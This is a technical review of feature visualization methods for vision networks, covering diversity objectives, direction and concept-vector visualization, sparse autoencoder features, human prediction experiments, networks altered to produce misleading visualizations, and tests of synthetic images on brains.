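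The results for a unit in fc6 were harder to interpret. Its top 1,000 photographs included turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but optimization produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from faces or cars. Nguyen and colleagues considered calling it a "something underwater" unit, but that wouldn't explain the bells and trucks. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of the images mattered. The round, goggle-like pattern mattered most in all four synthetic images they examined, and in photographs the unit also responded to wheels and heads. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the unit is polysemantic or responds to a round shape that these things share.

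### Requiring the images to differ

*Feature Visualization* needs no photographs to produce variety. It optimizes several images at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, it calculates the Gram matrix of a layer:

G[k, l] = Σᵢⱼ h[i, j, k] · h[i, j, l]

The entry G[k, l] is large if channels k and l are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term is

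D = −Σₐ Σ_b≠a cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where a and b run over the images, and the cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. The search maximizes the unit's activations and D together.

Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In one image, each channel has an activation of 1 at a different position, which gives the flattened matrix (1, 0, 0, 1). In another image, both channels have an activation of 1 at the same position, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine is

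(1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / (√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71

The sum includes every pair twice, so this pair contributes −1.41 to D. The search changes the images to lower the 0.71. Moving a pattern to another position leaves the matrix unchanged, so the search can't raise D by shifting the same picture.

Adding this term revealed four different curved patterns for unit 97 of mixed4a, as well as the varied images for units 143, 9 and 55. It can also add objects unrelated to the unit. Suppose two images contain only fur, and the second channel responds to eyes. Both matrices are (1, 0, 0, 0), and their cosine is 1. Drawing an eye elsewhere in one image changes its matrix to (1, 0, 0, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.71, even if the eye has no effect on the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports such stray eyes.

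An object that appears in only one of the images may come from the diversity term. Features shared by all the images are better evidence of what the unit responds to, because they appear even though the term penalizes similarity. An image that strongly activates the unit despite lacking some feature shows that the unit doesn't need that feature. For example, unit 143 responded to images without eyes.

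The images can also differ in ways that photographs don't. For the ball detector, one would like to see footballs, golf balls and tennis balls separately, but the term doesn't reward dividing the images into natural categories. According to *Feature Visualization*, clustering photographs can separate such categories better but may be less useful for predicting how the network behaves on other data.

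Cadena and colleagues use a different term, which depends only on the two most similar images in the batch:

maximize Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

P is an image model's estimate of how likely the image is, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the layer before the unit's own. The objective uses the smallest distance between any two images because the average can be large even when many images are duplicates. For example, a unit might respond equally to a line anywhere between positions 0 and 9. Four images with the line at 0, 0, 9 and 9 have an average distance of 6 and a smallest distance of 0. Four with the line at 0, 3, 6 and 9 have a lower average, 5, but a smallest distance of 3. The Gram-matrix term adds up all pairs, so it can also favour duplicates.

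Cadena and colleagues chose λ by repeatedly doubling it and taking the largest value that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. This rule allows some weak images, since five images at 100% and one at 40% average 90%.

Adding the diversity term to the search increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 for units in an early layer of VGG-19. The images varied much less for units in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the variety can't come from the search alone. Nguyen and colleagues had seen no noticeable facets in CaffeNet's first two layers and only slight ones in the third. The networks differ, but Cadena and colleagues argue that methods based on different starting points miss much of the variety.

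Some of the VGG-19 units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the lines' position or angle. Others responded to a shape at a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the receptive field, even when its size and colour changed. Maximizing a whole channel often hides this difference. For example, one unit responded to a circular pattern with rays, but the larger image made by maximizing its whole channel looked like a field of edges. ResNet-50 had hardly any texture units in its early layers, which Cadena and colleagues suggest may be why style transfer works better with VGG.

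### Steering towards a chosen theme

CLIP's neurons can have facets that look completely different from each other. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. To show such facets separately, Goh and colleagues choose a theme in advance:

1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces or buildings.
2. Train a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations in a lower layer, to distinguish them from other natural images.
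3. Maximize f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the lower layer, f calculates the neuron's activation from them, w contains the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The gradient limits the search to parts of the theme that affect the neuron. Suppose two channels respond to text, and the probe gives both a weight of 1. Raising the first channel's activation by 1 raises the neuron's activation by 2, but the second channel has no effect on the neuron, so ∇f = (2, 0). Maximizing wᵀg(x) would reward activation in both channels, while the formula above rewards it only in the first.

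Goh and colleagues report that the pictures are far better with the gradient than without it, but they give no measurements. Using g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) instead of the plain activations in the diversity term also greatly improved the pictures. In the fur example, this change would remove the reward for drawing an eye, since the gradient for the eye channel is zero.

A face in a face-themed picture is weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces, because the researcher set the method to produce one. Goh and colleagues also looked at photographs and images of English words that activated each neuron. One neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". When the researchers wrote "trash" eight times on each of 1,000 validation photographs, a classifier built on CLIP changed its label to "waste container" for 95.4% of them. This supports the claim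 that the neuron responds to text, without relying on a synthetic image.

### Splitting the unit

Some later methods divide a polysemantic unit before visualizing it. *PURE* (2024) separates a neuron's responses according to the circuits, or groups of connections, in earlier layers that produce them. It shows the results with real photographs cropped to the relevant part. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a channel with several new ones, each responding to only one of the concepts. Ordinary activation maximization then works on each new channel, but the pictures come from an altered network, as with the masks of Wei and colleagues.

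Görgün and colleagues show MACO's single picture of a polysemantic unit beside separate VITAL pictures of its concepts. VITAL matches reference photographs, so the concepts it can show presumably depend on those photographs.

### How many facets are there?

None of these methods can show that every facet has been found. With clustering, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, and Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number an open question. Rare facets are easy to miss. For example, if only five of the photographs show a facet, they make up at most a third of the 15 averaged together.

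*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) points out that the choice of photographs also affects which images appear as a neuron's top examples, and that looking only at those examples ignores the rest of the neuron's behaviour. Goh and colleagues found that some CLIP neurons also respond, more weakly, to related things. For example, a "morning" neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. Cadena's 90% threshold would tend to exclude facets like this.

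To study weaker responses, Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated one neuron to different degrees, and a person labelled them without knowing the activations. The results show what typically causes each level of activation. This method can still miss a rare kind of image that the neuron fails to respond to, because most images also have activations near zero and far outnumber it.

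Cadena and colleagues searched a network trained to predict the responses of neurons in the monkey visual cortex and found only the two known cell types. They make the stronger claim that these cells probably have no other major invariances. The search result is some evidence for this, but the search can end at a local maximum, and it is biased against patterns that are unlikely under the image model P.

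If a photograph activates the unit strongly but resembles none of the synthetic images, those images are missing a facet. Even if no such photograph turns up, the unit may have facets that the collection of photographs doesn't contain.

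## How are directions and combinations of neurons visualized?

When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a combination of neurons may match one of them more cleanly. In activation space, a combination is a direction v, a list with one weight for each channel. If h is the list of activations at one position in a layer, the usual objective is the dot product

a(x) = h · v = Σₖ h[k] v[k]

If v has a weight of 1 for one channel and 0 for the rest, its dot product with the activations at one position is the activation of a single neuron. Summing this over all positions is equivalent to a channel objective.

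### Dot product or cosine?

The dot product measures only the part of an image's activations that lies along the direction v. Take a layer with two channels and v = (1, 0). An image with activations (10, 10) scores 10 and one with activations (8, 1) scores only 8, although (8, 1) points almost exactly along v and (10, 10) points 45° away from it. Maximizing the dot product can therefore favor patterns that make all the activations large, and the resulting picture may contain things that have little to do with v.

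Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, correct for this by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

With n = 0 this is the plain dot product, and larger values of n give the angle more weight.

| Objective | h = (10, 10) | h = (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product (n = 0) | 10 | 8 |
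| Dot product × cosine (n = 1) | 7.07 | 7.94 |
| Dot product × cosine⁴ (n = 4) | 2.50 | 7.76 |
| Cosine alone | 0.71 | 0.99 |

At (10, 10), the gradient of the dot product with respect to the activations is (1, 0), which does not direct the search to lower the second channel. With n = 1, the gradient is (1.06, −0.35), and the search removes patterns that excite the second channel. An odd n makes the exponent n + 1 even, so activations of (−8, −1) also score 7.94 although they point the opposite way. If activations or weights can be negative, the software has to handle negative cosines separately.

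*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) maximizes only the cosine between the activations and the direction. The cosine doesn't depend on the strength of the activations, so (0.08, 0.01) scores as well as (8, 1), and the finished image may hardly activate the direction at all. The gradient also shrinks as the activations grow, and is ten times smaller at (10, 10) than at (1, 1).

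The more faithful objective depends on what v represents. A neuron in the next layer with weights v computes the dot product, so it responds more to (10, 10) than to (8, 1), and penalizing the second channel would hide this. If v is a pattern of activations recorded from a photograph, the proportions between the channels are part of what the visualization should show, and the cosine helps preserve them.

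Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activations, which rescales activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction, can improve the pictures. They don't fully understand why. It may help because angles otherwise depend mostly on the channels with the largest values. If one channel typically reaches 100 and another only 1, even a large relative change in the weaker one barely changes the angle.

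### Are single neurons better targets than random directions?

Researchers have disagreed about whether single neurons are more interpretable than random directions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah and colleagues consider their own experience broadly consistent with both results, since random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did. They give no rates, and they hand-picked the random directions they show for interpretability.

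One reason to expect neurons to be special is that the network sets each neuron's sum to zero separately when it is negative, as with the feed-forward neurons of a transformer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite later work arguing that whether neurons are special depends on the network's architecture.

Random directions could look meaningful even if neurons are the better units. Suppose one channel detects dogs, another detects wheels, and a direction weights them 0.6 and 0.8. Photographs of dogs have activations of (10, 0) and score 6, while photographs of wheels have activations of (0, 5) and score 4. The top photographs all show dogs, although the direction gives more weight to wheels. Judged only by those photographs, the direction would seem as clear as a dog neuron. An optimized image might contain both dogs and wheels, since optimization can raise both activations at once.

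The results also depend on the measure. *Network Dissection* tests how well a unit's activations match a broad set of labelled visual concepts, so it misses a direction that tracks something without a label. On balance, the evidence favours neurons over random directions, but a carefully chosen direction could still be a much better unit of analysis than a neuron. Directions could also accommodate more concepts than there are neurons, because a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

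*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that going through neurons one at a time is difficult because layers commonly have thousands of dimensions and several neurons fire together to represent a concept. The alternative is to visualize directions, but *Feature Visualization* says that almost nothing is known about how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

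### Adding two neurons

The simplest combination is the sum of two neurons' activations. When Olah and colleagues maximized the sum for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black and white mosaic. One can also start with an image that activates one neuron and look for the changes that would make it activate another as well, which a fixed collection of photographs can't show.

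Maximizing the sum of two neurons' activations doesn't always produce an image that activates both. If the best image for either neuron alone gives a sum of 10, and the best compromise activates each neuron at 7, the compromise scores higher, with a sum of 14. If the compromise activates each at only 4, its sum is 8, and an image for one neuron scores higher. A picture with both patterns therefore shows that the two neurons can be strongly active at once, at least in a synthetic image.

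Summing the dot products over positions also doesn't require the patterns to merge. For example, with two positions and v = (1, 1), an image with one pattern at each position could have activations of (10, 0) and (0, 10), while an image with a blend at both could have (5, 5) and (5, 5). The dot products add up to 20 in both cases. Multiplying each dot product by its cosine before summing gives 14.1 for the separate patterns and 20 for the blend. Whether a picture shows a true mixture or two things side by side can therefore depend on the objective, even with the same network and neurons.

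A blended picture is not evidence that the network combines the two neurons, because it was the researcher who added them together. One could add a neuron from AlexNet to a neuron from GoogLeNet and probably get a blended picture too, although the two networks never exchange information. To find out whether a network combines two of its neurons, one would have to look at later layers, for example for a unit that responds much more to both patterns together than to either alone.

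Olah and colleagues also made series of pictures that lead from one neuron to another, by maximizing

(1 − t) a₁(x) + t a₂(x)

for several values of t between 0 and 1. The transition need not be gradual. Suppose the available images give activations of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). The mixed image is best only for t between 0.4 and 0.6, so the picture would change abruptly twice. If the mixed image gave only (4, 4), it would never be best, and the picture would switch from one neuron's pattern to the other's at t = 0.5.

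Real searches have many more images to choose from, but Olah and colleagues still needed two extra techniques to get series that looked good. They added an alignment term, which favours frames with similar activations in a lower layer, and built each frame partly from a shared image, as described earlier. Both techniques make objects line up from one frame to the next, so the series is smooth partly because of the method. The differences between frames are more informative than the smoothness, because they appear even though the method favours similarity.

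### Activations from a photograph

A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs of channels and more than 22 million groups of three, too many to look at. One solution is to visualize only the combinations that occur when the network processes real images.

Olah and Satyanarayan visualize the combinations of neurons that a single photograph activates. For each photograph, the network produces a vector of 512 activations at each position of a 14 × 14 grid. One way to make a vector readable is to list its most active neurons, each beside a picture made in advance. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the pictures for one position might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur. Another way is an activation grid, which treats each whole vector as a direction and optimizes one small image for it. The 196 images are then arranged in the same grid as their positions.

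Unlike feature inversion, an activation grid can exaggerate what the network detected. Each cell's image reflects the direction of the activation vector at that position but not its length, so a weak detection can look as vivid as a strong one. Olah and Satyanarayan therefore also scale each cell's area by the length of its vector.

To reduce the number of images, they divide the activations into groups with non-negative matrix factorization. This method writes the table of activations, with one row per position and one column per channel, as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. Suppose four positions have these activations:

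| Position | Activations | Amount of group A | Amount of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Group A is the direction (2, 1, 0) and group B is (0, 0, 3). Two images now replace four, and the amounts show where each group is active. In real layers, the factorization only approximates the activations. Because no value can be negative, groups can add to each other but not cancel out. This constraint makes the factorization less efficient, but Olah and Satyanarayan found that the groups seemed more independent and meaningful.

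The groups describe only the photograph they came from and must be recalculated for each new one. Two channels that are always active together in one photograph end up in the same group, even if the network uses them separately in others. The groups also depend on which table is factorized. Olah and Satyanarayan factorized the activations, which emphasizes what the network detected, while factorizing the gradients would emphasize what could change the network's output.

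### Activation atlases

An activation atlas extends the idea from one photograph to a million. Carter and colleagues made theirs for GoogLeNet in these steps:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each, away from the edges.
2. Arrange the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm with the same purpose as t-SNE.
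3. Divide the map into square cells and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimize an image for each average, using the cosine-weighted objective and the random transformations from *Feature Visualization*.

In a middle layer, the resulting map had regions of animal heads, fur, water, text, people, fruit, and legs on various kinds of ground. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often sufficient.

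Averaging can create combinations of activations that never occurred. If half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), and the search generates an image with both patterns even though no photograph produced both at that position. This is less likely when a cell contains only similar vectors, but a flat map can't preserve all the distances in a 512-dimensional space, so dissimilar vectors can share a cell. Carter and colleagues also warn that a poorly chosen cell size can hide important features in the averages.

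Carter and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms instead of squares, but judged the images worse and harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that people could zoom into, which squares make easier. Their preference is reasonable for an overview, but better-looking images aren't evidence that the squares' averages represent the photographs better. A clustering algorithm such as k-means would seem safer in that respect, because its averages lie close to groups of real activations by design.

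The atlas can only show what appears in the sampled images. It also doesn't preserve the fact that each vector is a mixture of separate neurons, so it can't be used to predict what a new mixture would look like. A path that is smooth on the flat map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in activation space.

### Concept vectors

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for its direction, rather than collecting directions and then interpreting them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for 148 concepts. For the concept of a car, for example, they took 50 photographs that contained a car and 50 that didn't, and recorded their activations in a late layer of ResNet-50. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two sets. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector.

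This layer produces 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 activations for an image 224 pixels wide, and the probe has a weight for each. With so many weights and only 100 photographs, the probes separated the training photographs perfectly for every concept. Many other directions would have done so too, and training does not guarantee that the probe's direction represents cars rather than the roads they stand on.

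The synthetic images exposed this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Lucent's standard random transformations while maximizing the cosine, and the image for "car" appeared to show vegetation and pieces of road. To test this interpretation, they collected photographs without cars that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained another probe to recognize them. Although their training photographs never contained the concept, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy on test photographs across all the concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the two kinds of vector was 0.62.

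If v is the ordinary vector and u is the one trained on mistakes, both of length 1, then

v − (v · u) u

is what remains of v after removing everything that points along u. With a cosine of 0.62, the remainder has a length of 0.78. For "car", the picture of the remainder showed far less road and vegetation. Another type of probe, trained to match the outlines of objects, gave boats with less water and horses with less grass or hay.

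The road in the first picture is good evidence that the vector mixes cars with roads, since the test with mistaken photographs supports the same conclusion. But it isn't evidence that ResNet-50 needs a road to recognize a car. The network may represent cars and roads separately, and the probe may have mixed them because they appear together in the photographs.

The objective also affects these pictures. The cosine covers all 49 positions, so an image scores best when nearly every position contributes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use this to explain why the real photographs closest to one of their car vectors showed very large cars. The same effect could enlarge or repeat objects in a synthetic image. Some properties of a vector may not appear in the pictures. Heatmaps showed that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a photograph, possibly as a sign of sky. According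 to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, other visualization methods don't easily reveal this. Random shifts and crops would also tend to hide it, as they do for transformer features that depend on position.

### CRAFT concepts and sparse autoencoder features

Other methods find directions without labelled concepts, so someone has to interpret the directions afterwards. CRAFT finds the main directions for a class by applying non-negative matrix factorization to a network's activations. Fel and colleagues used it on a ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then visualized each direction with MACO, optimizing an image so that its activations aligned with the direction as closely as possible. They show each image beside crops of real photographs that match the same direction, to make viewers less likely to see only what they expect. The crops are a useful check because, unlike MACO's images,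 they don't have fixed frequency strengths.

Sparse autoencoder features usually need no special objective. In SALVE, Flovik calculates a feature's activation as

φ = w · h + b

where w is the feature's list of weights in the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that reads the layer's activations. The constant b disappears from the gradient, so maximizing the feature is the same as maximizing the dot product with w. For ResNet-18, h is the average of each of the 512 channels over all positions. The feature therefore has no information about where a pattern lies, and a picture with several golf balls is no evidence that it responds to groups of them.

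The autoencoder also has a decoder, which rebuilds the activations using its own direction for each feature, and this can differ from the encoder's direction. If a fur channel and an ear channel are often active together, an ear feature's encoder weights might be (−0.5, 1), so that fur alone doesn't activate it, while its decoder direction is (0, 1). Maximizing the feature produces an image of what activates it, which depends on the encoder's weights. Flovik's experiments on controlling the classifier use the decoder's direction, so the image may not show what they change.

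Flovik's features can be negative, and he ranks them for each class by the absolute value of their average activation. A feature could therefore rank high for a class because it is strongly negative there. Maximizing it would show the opposite of what the class contains, so one would have to minimize it instead.

Many other autoencoders set weak features to exactly zero or keep only the few strongest. For these autoencoders, as for inactive neurons, maximizing the weighted sum before the cutoff is better.

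A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its own training as well as on the network being studied. Flovik repeated the training from different random starting weights and found that the autoencoder could learn different features, although suppressing a class's main feature had a consistent effect on the classifier. A clear picture of a feature therefore doesn't establish that the network uses that direction as a unit. Finding a similar direction in several separately trained autoencoders would be better evidence.

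## Does the synthetic image show what the unit responds to in real images?

The main argument for synthesis, from *Feature Visualization*, is that optimization separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Photographs that activate a unit contain the cause of the response and whatever usually accompanies it.
2. The search changes the image only in ways that raise the activation.
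3. The optimized image therefore shows the cause without the accompaniments.
4. Whatever produces the extreme activation of that image also produces the ordinary activations in photographs.

People rarely state the last step, but anyone who uses the picture to understand how a network handles photographs relies on it.

A single photograph can't show which of its features a unit responds to, but a large collection can help narrow it down. If a unit responds to eyes and its top photographs show a dog, a cat and a toy, the eyes may be all that the three have in common. Similarly, the spoon among the fur detector's top photographs showed that the unit didn't need a dog. Features that always occur together remain ambiguous, but editing a photograph can separate them.

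The claim that every change raises the activation holds only for a search without regularizers, which usually produces static. Regularized methods can add content that doesn't raise the activation. For example, a generator can add legs to a patch of fur, and MACO fills the image with waves that may not affect the unit. The claim is therefore weakest for the images that people can read. A change may also raise the activation only because of what is already in the image. If a unit's activation is the amount of fur times the amount of stripes, adding stripes to a photograph without fur doesn't change the activation.

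Even if the search finds the image that most activates a unit, that image can be a poor guide to what the unit responds to in photographs. Suppose a unit's activation is 10f + 30g, where f is the amount of fur and g is the strength of a fine grid. In photographs, f ranges from 0 to 1 but g never exceeds 0.05, so fur contributes up to 10 and the grid at most 1.5. A search that limits f² + g² to 1 ends at f = 0.32 and g = 0.95, so the synthetic image mostly shows a grid. Someone who used it to predict the unit's response to photographs would look for grids, even though fur can contribute much more to that response.

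Keeping g within its natural range would fix this. Regularizers do something similar, but they weaken the claim that every change raises the activation.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that optimization generally gives one extreme example, while a dataset shows the whole range of activations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues add in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) that the synthetic image may miss features that produce, say, 70% of the unit's maximum activation.

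### Can people predict which photograph activates a unit?

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people predict activations. Participants saw images that activate a channel of GoogLeNet very strongly and, in most conditions, images that activate it very little. The images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose the one they thought activates the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

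| Images shown | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest | 23 | About 65% | 73% |

Without any images to learn from, people's accuracy was close to chance, so the synthetic images did help. But photographs helped more, and in the smaller experiment people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than other participants. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable than for random ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

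This test favours photographs because participants can answer correctly using features that often appear alongside the one that causes the response. If a channel responds to dogs and its top photographs show dogs on grass, a participant can choose the new photograph with grass and usually be right. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting typical activations, but the test can't establish whether people know which part of a photograph causes the response.

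### Can people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph?

Comments from reviewers and audiences on that work led Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues to run a second experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed.

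One study made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each with its average colour. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The 323 participants, recruited online, each saw only one kind of reference image.

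| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or blurred photographs with one sharp patch | 66–67% |

The synthetic images improved accuracy significantly, but by little more than one correct answer in the 18 main trials. They had no advantage over photographs in the kind of task where the causal argument predicts one. Simple rules that use no reference images also did fairly well. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible gave 63% correct answers, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

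Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so the participants were probably not just careless.

However, the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real difference between the methods. The blurred photographs left sharp the patch whose removal lowers the activation most, so they showed the cause almost directly, yet they helped no more than the other images. A square of fixed size also can't cover an irregular feature exactly, and people tended to do better when the two copies' activations differed more. The result is good evidence that synthetic images from this method don't have a large advantage, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

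MACO and VITAL later used similar tests and found larger benefits from newer methods, but they compared synthetic images with each other or with no images, not with photographs.

### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

A synthetic image could also mislead every viewer, however careful. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks that behave normally on photographs but produce arbitrary feature visualizations.

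One of their methods adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose F is the activation of the "feather" output and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the search. The new output is

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is larger than D or F can be. With k = 100, a photograph of feathers might give F = 12, D = 1 and E = 1. The first term is then zero and the second is 12, so A equals F. For an image from the search, E is 0, which makes the second term zero and leaves A = D. The gradient comes only from the doughnut unit, so the search draws a doughnut for an output that detects feathers in photographs.

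The classifier can easily tell synthetic images from natural ones because the synthetic image looks unnatural throughout the search, from the random start to the finished picture. It was right on 99.49% of images it hadn't seen in training. When Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit with such a classifier to every class output, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The circuits let them swap the synthetic images of different classes or make the search produce the Mona Lisa.

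The paper's other method needs no classifier. It adds a filter to each unit in a layer of ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the filter's output is zero for photographs. The search reaches much higher activations than photographs do, so the filter eventually switches on and its pattern dominates the image. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

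Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, shouldn't rely on feature visualization to inspect a network that someone else trained. A company could hide what its network does by adding a circuit that makes the visualizations misleading. They concede that this may rarely be plausible, and say their main purpose was to prove that such networks can exist.

### Does this matter for an ordinary network?

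There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a detector for synthetic images, and the altered networks aren't evidence that it does. But the weakness used by the method without a classifier also exists in unaltered networks, because training on photographs doesn't directly constrain how a unit behaves at activations that no photograph produces. The search often ends at such activations.

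Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made pictures for its class outputs and compared the activations that these pictures produce in earlier layers with those that photographs of the same class produce. The comparison uses a rank correlation r, which depends on the order of the activations and not their size. They rescaled it so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class:

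similarity = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between photographs of different classes, 0.50 between photographs of the same class, and 0.32 between a synthetic image and photographs of its class, the similarity is 0.1.

The similarity was close to zero in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat produced activations about as similar to those for photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

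That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A picture that isolated the cause perfectly would also have a lower similarity, because it would leave out the sofa, the lighting and everything else that photographs of cats have in common. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features such as textures may differ, but expect object parts in the middle layers to match. Even in those layers, the correlation includes channels that hardly affect the "cat" output, so it can't show whether the channels that matter most behave differently. The result does show that the pictures produce very unusual activations in much of the network. Claiming that they still reveal how the network recognizes cats in photographs requires separate evidence.

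Photographs pass this check almost by definition, even when the cause of the unit's response appears alongside other things, so passing is not evidence that an image isolates that cause. Geirhos and colleagues also describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

### What a maximum can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could remove the problem. They assumed that an observer knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, and their activation values, and has to predict the activation of any other image.

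Units with identical visualizations can respond differently to other images, even when each unit is just a weighted sum of two pixels. If both pixels lie between 0 and 1, the units 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 6x₁ + x₂ both reach their maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are the same. But the image (1, 0) gives 3 for the first unit and 6 for the second.

For neural networks in general, the theorem is that every unit has a counterpart which the same images activate most and least, but for which the observer's prediction is wrong on some image by at least half the range of activations. An observer who always guessed the middle of the range would never be off by more than that. The observer can't even be sure whether an image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The same holds for activations that only increase as pixels get brighter. The observer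 is guaranteed to predict correctly only in trivial cases, such as a unit whose activation never changes or a weighted sum of a single input. Knowing that the activation changes very slowly from one image to the next can help in some cases.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that predictions will be accurate, but they can still be useful. It concerns the worst error on any possible image, so an observer who is right about practically every photograph could still fail by this measure. It also allows any network as the counterpart, however unlikely training is to produce it. This is how Geirhos and colleagues explain why people did better than chance in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. They leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units whose responses people can predict.

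The type of limit on the image also matters. If the image's length, rather than each pixel, is limited to at most 1, the two units above have different best images, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.99, 0.16). Under this limit, the best image for a weighted sum and its activation determine all the weights. The calculation doesn't carry over to deep networks, but it suggests that units closer to a weighted sum should be easier to understand from a picture.

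In data on 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues found weak evidence that people predict a unit's activations better when the search for its synthetic image follows a straighter path. They started searches from the photographs that activated each unit most and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. People's predictions were better when the direction changed less at the start of the search (rank correlation −0.36), but another measure of the path's straightness showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

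### Testing the images on brains

Neuroscientists can test a synthetic image without relying on the network that produced it. They fit a model that uses an artificial network to predict brain responses, generate an image that maximizes a predicted response, and show it to a living subject. If the image only exploited a quirk of the artificial network, the brain would probably not respond as predicted.

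Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with people. Their data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The procedure was:

1. Run film clips through Inception V3 and reduce its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame.
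2. Fit a weighted sum of these numbers to each voxel's response while people watched the same clips.
3. Optimize an image for the predicted response of a voxel, or the average over a brain region, using Fourier coefficients and random transformations.
4. Show the images for whole regions to people in the scanner.

The images for a face-responsive region contained parts of faces, and those for a scene-responsive region looked like scenes. In each of two subjects, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for that region. The difference was significant in three regions for one subject but in only one region for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to the images made for that region.

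In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues drove neurons in macaque visual area V4 with images optimized through one layer of a network. Shinkle and Lescroart built on this work. Others had already used evolutionary searches, trained generators and diffusion models for the same purpose.

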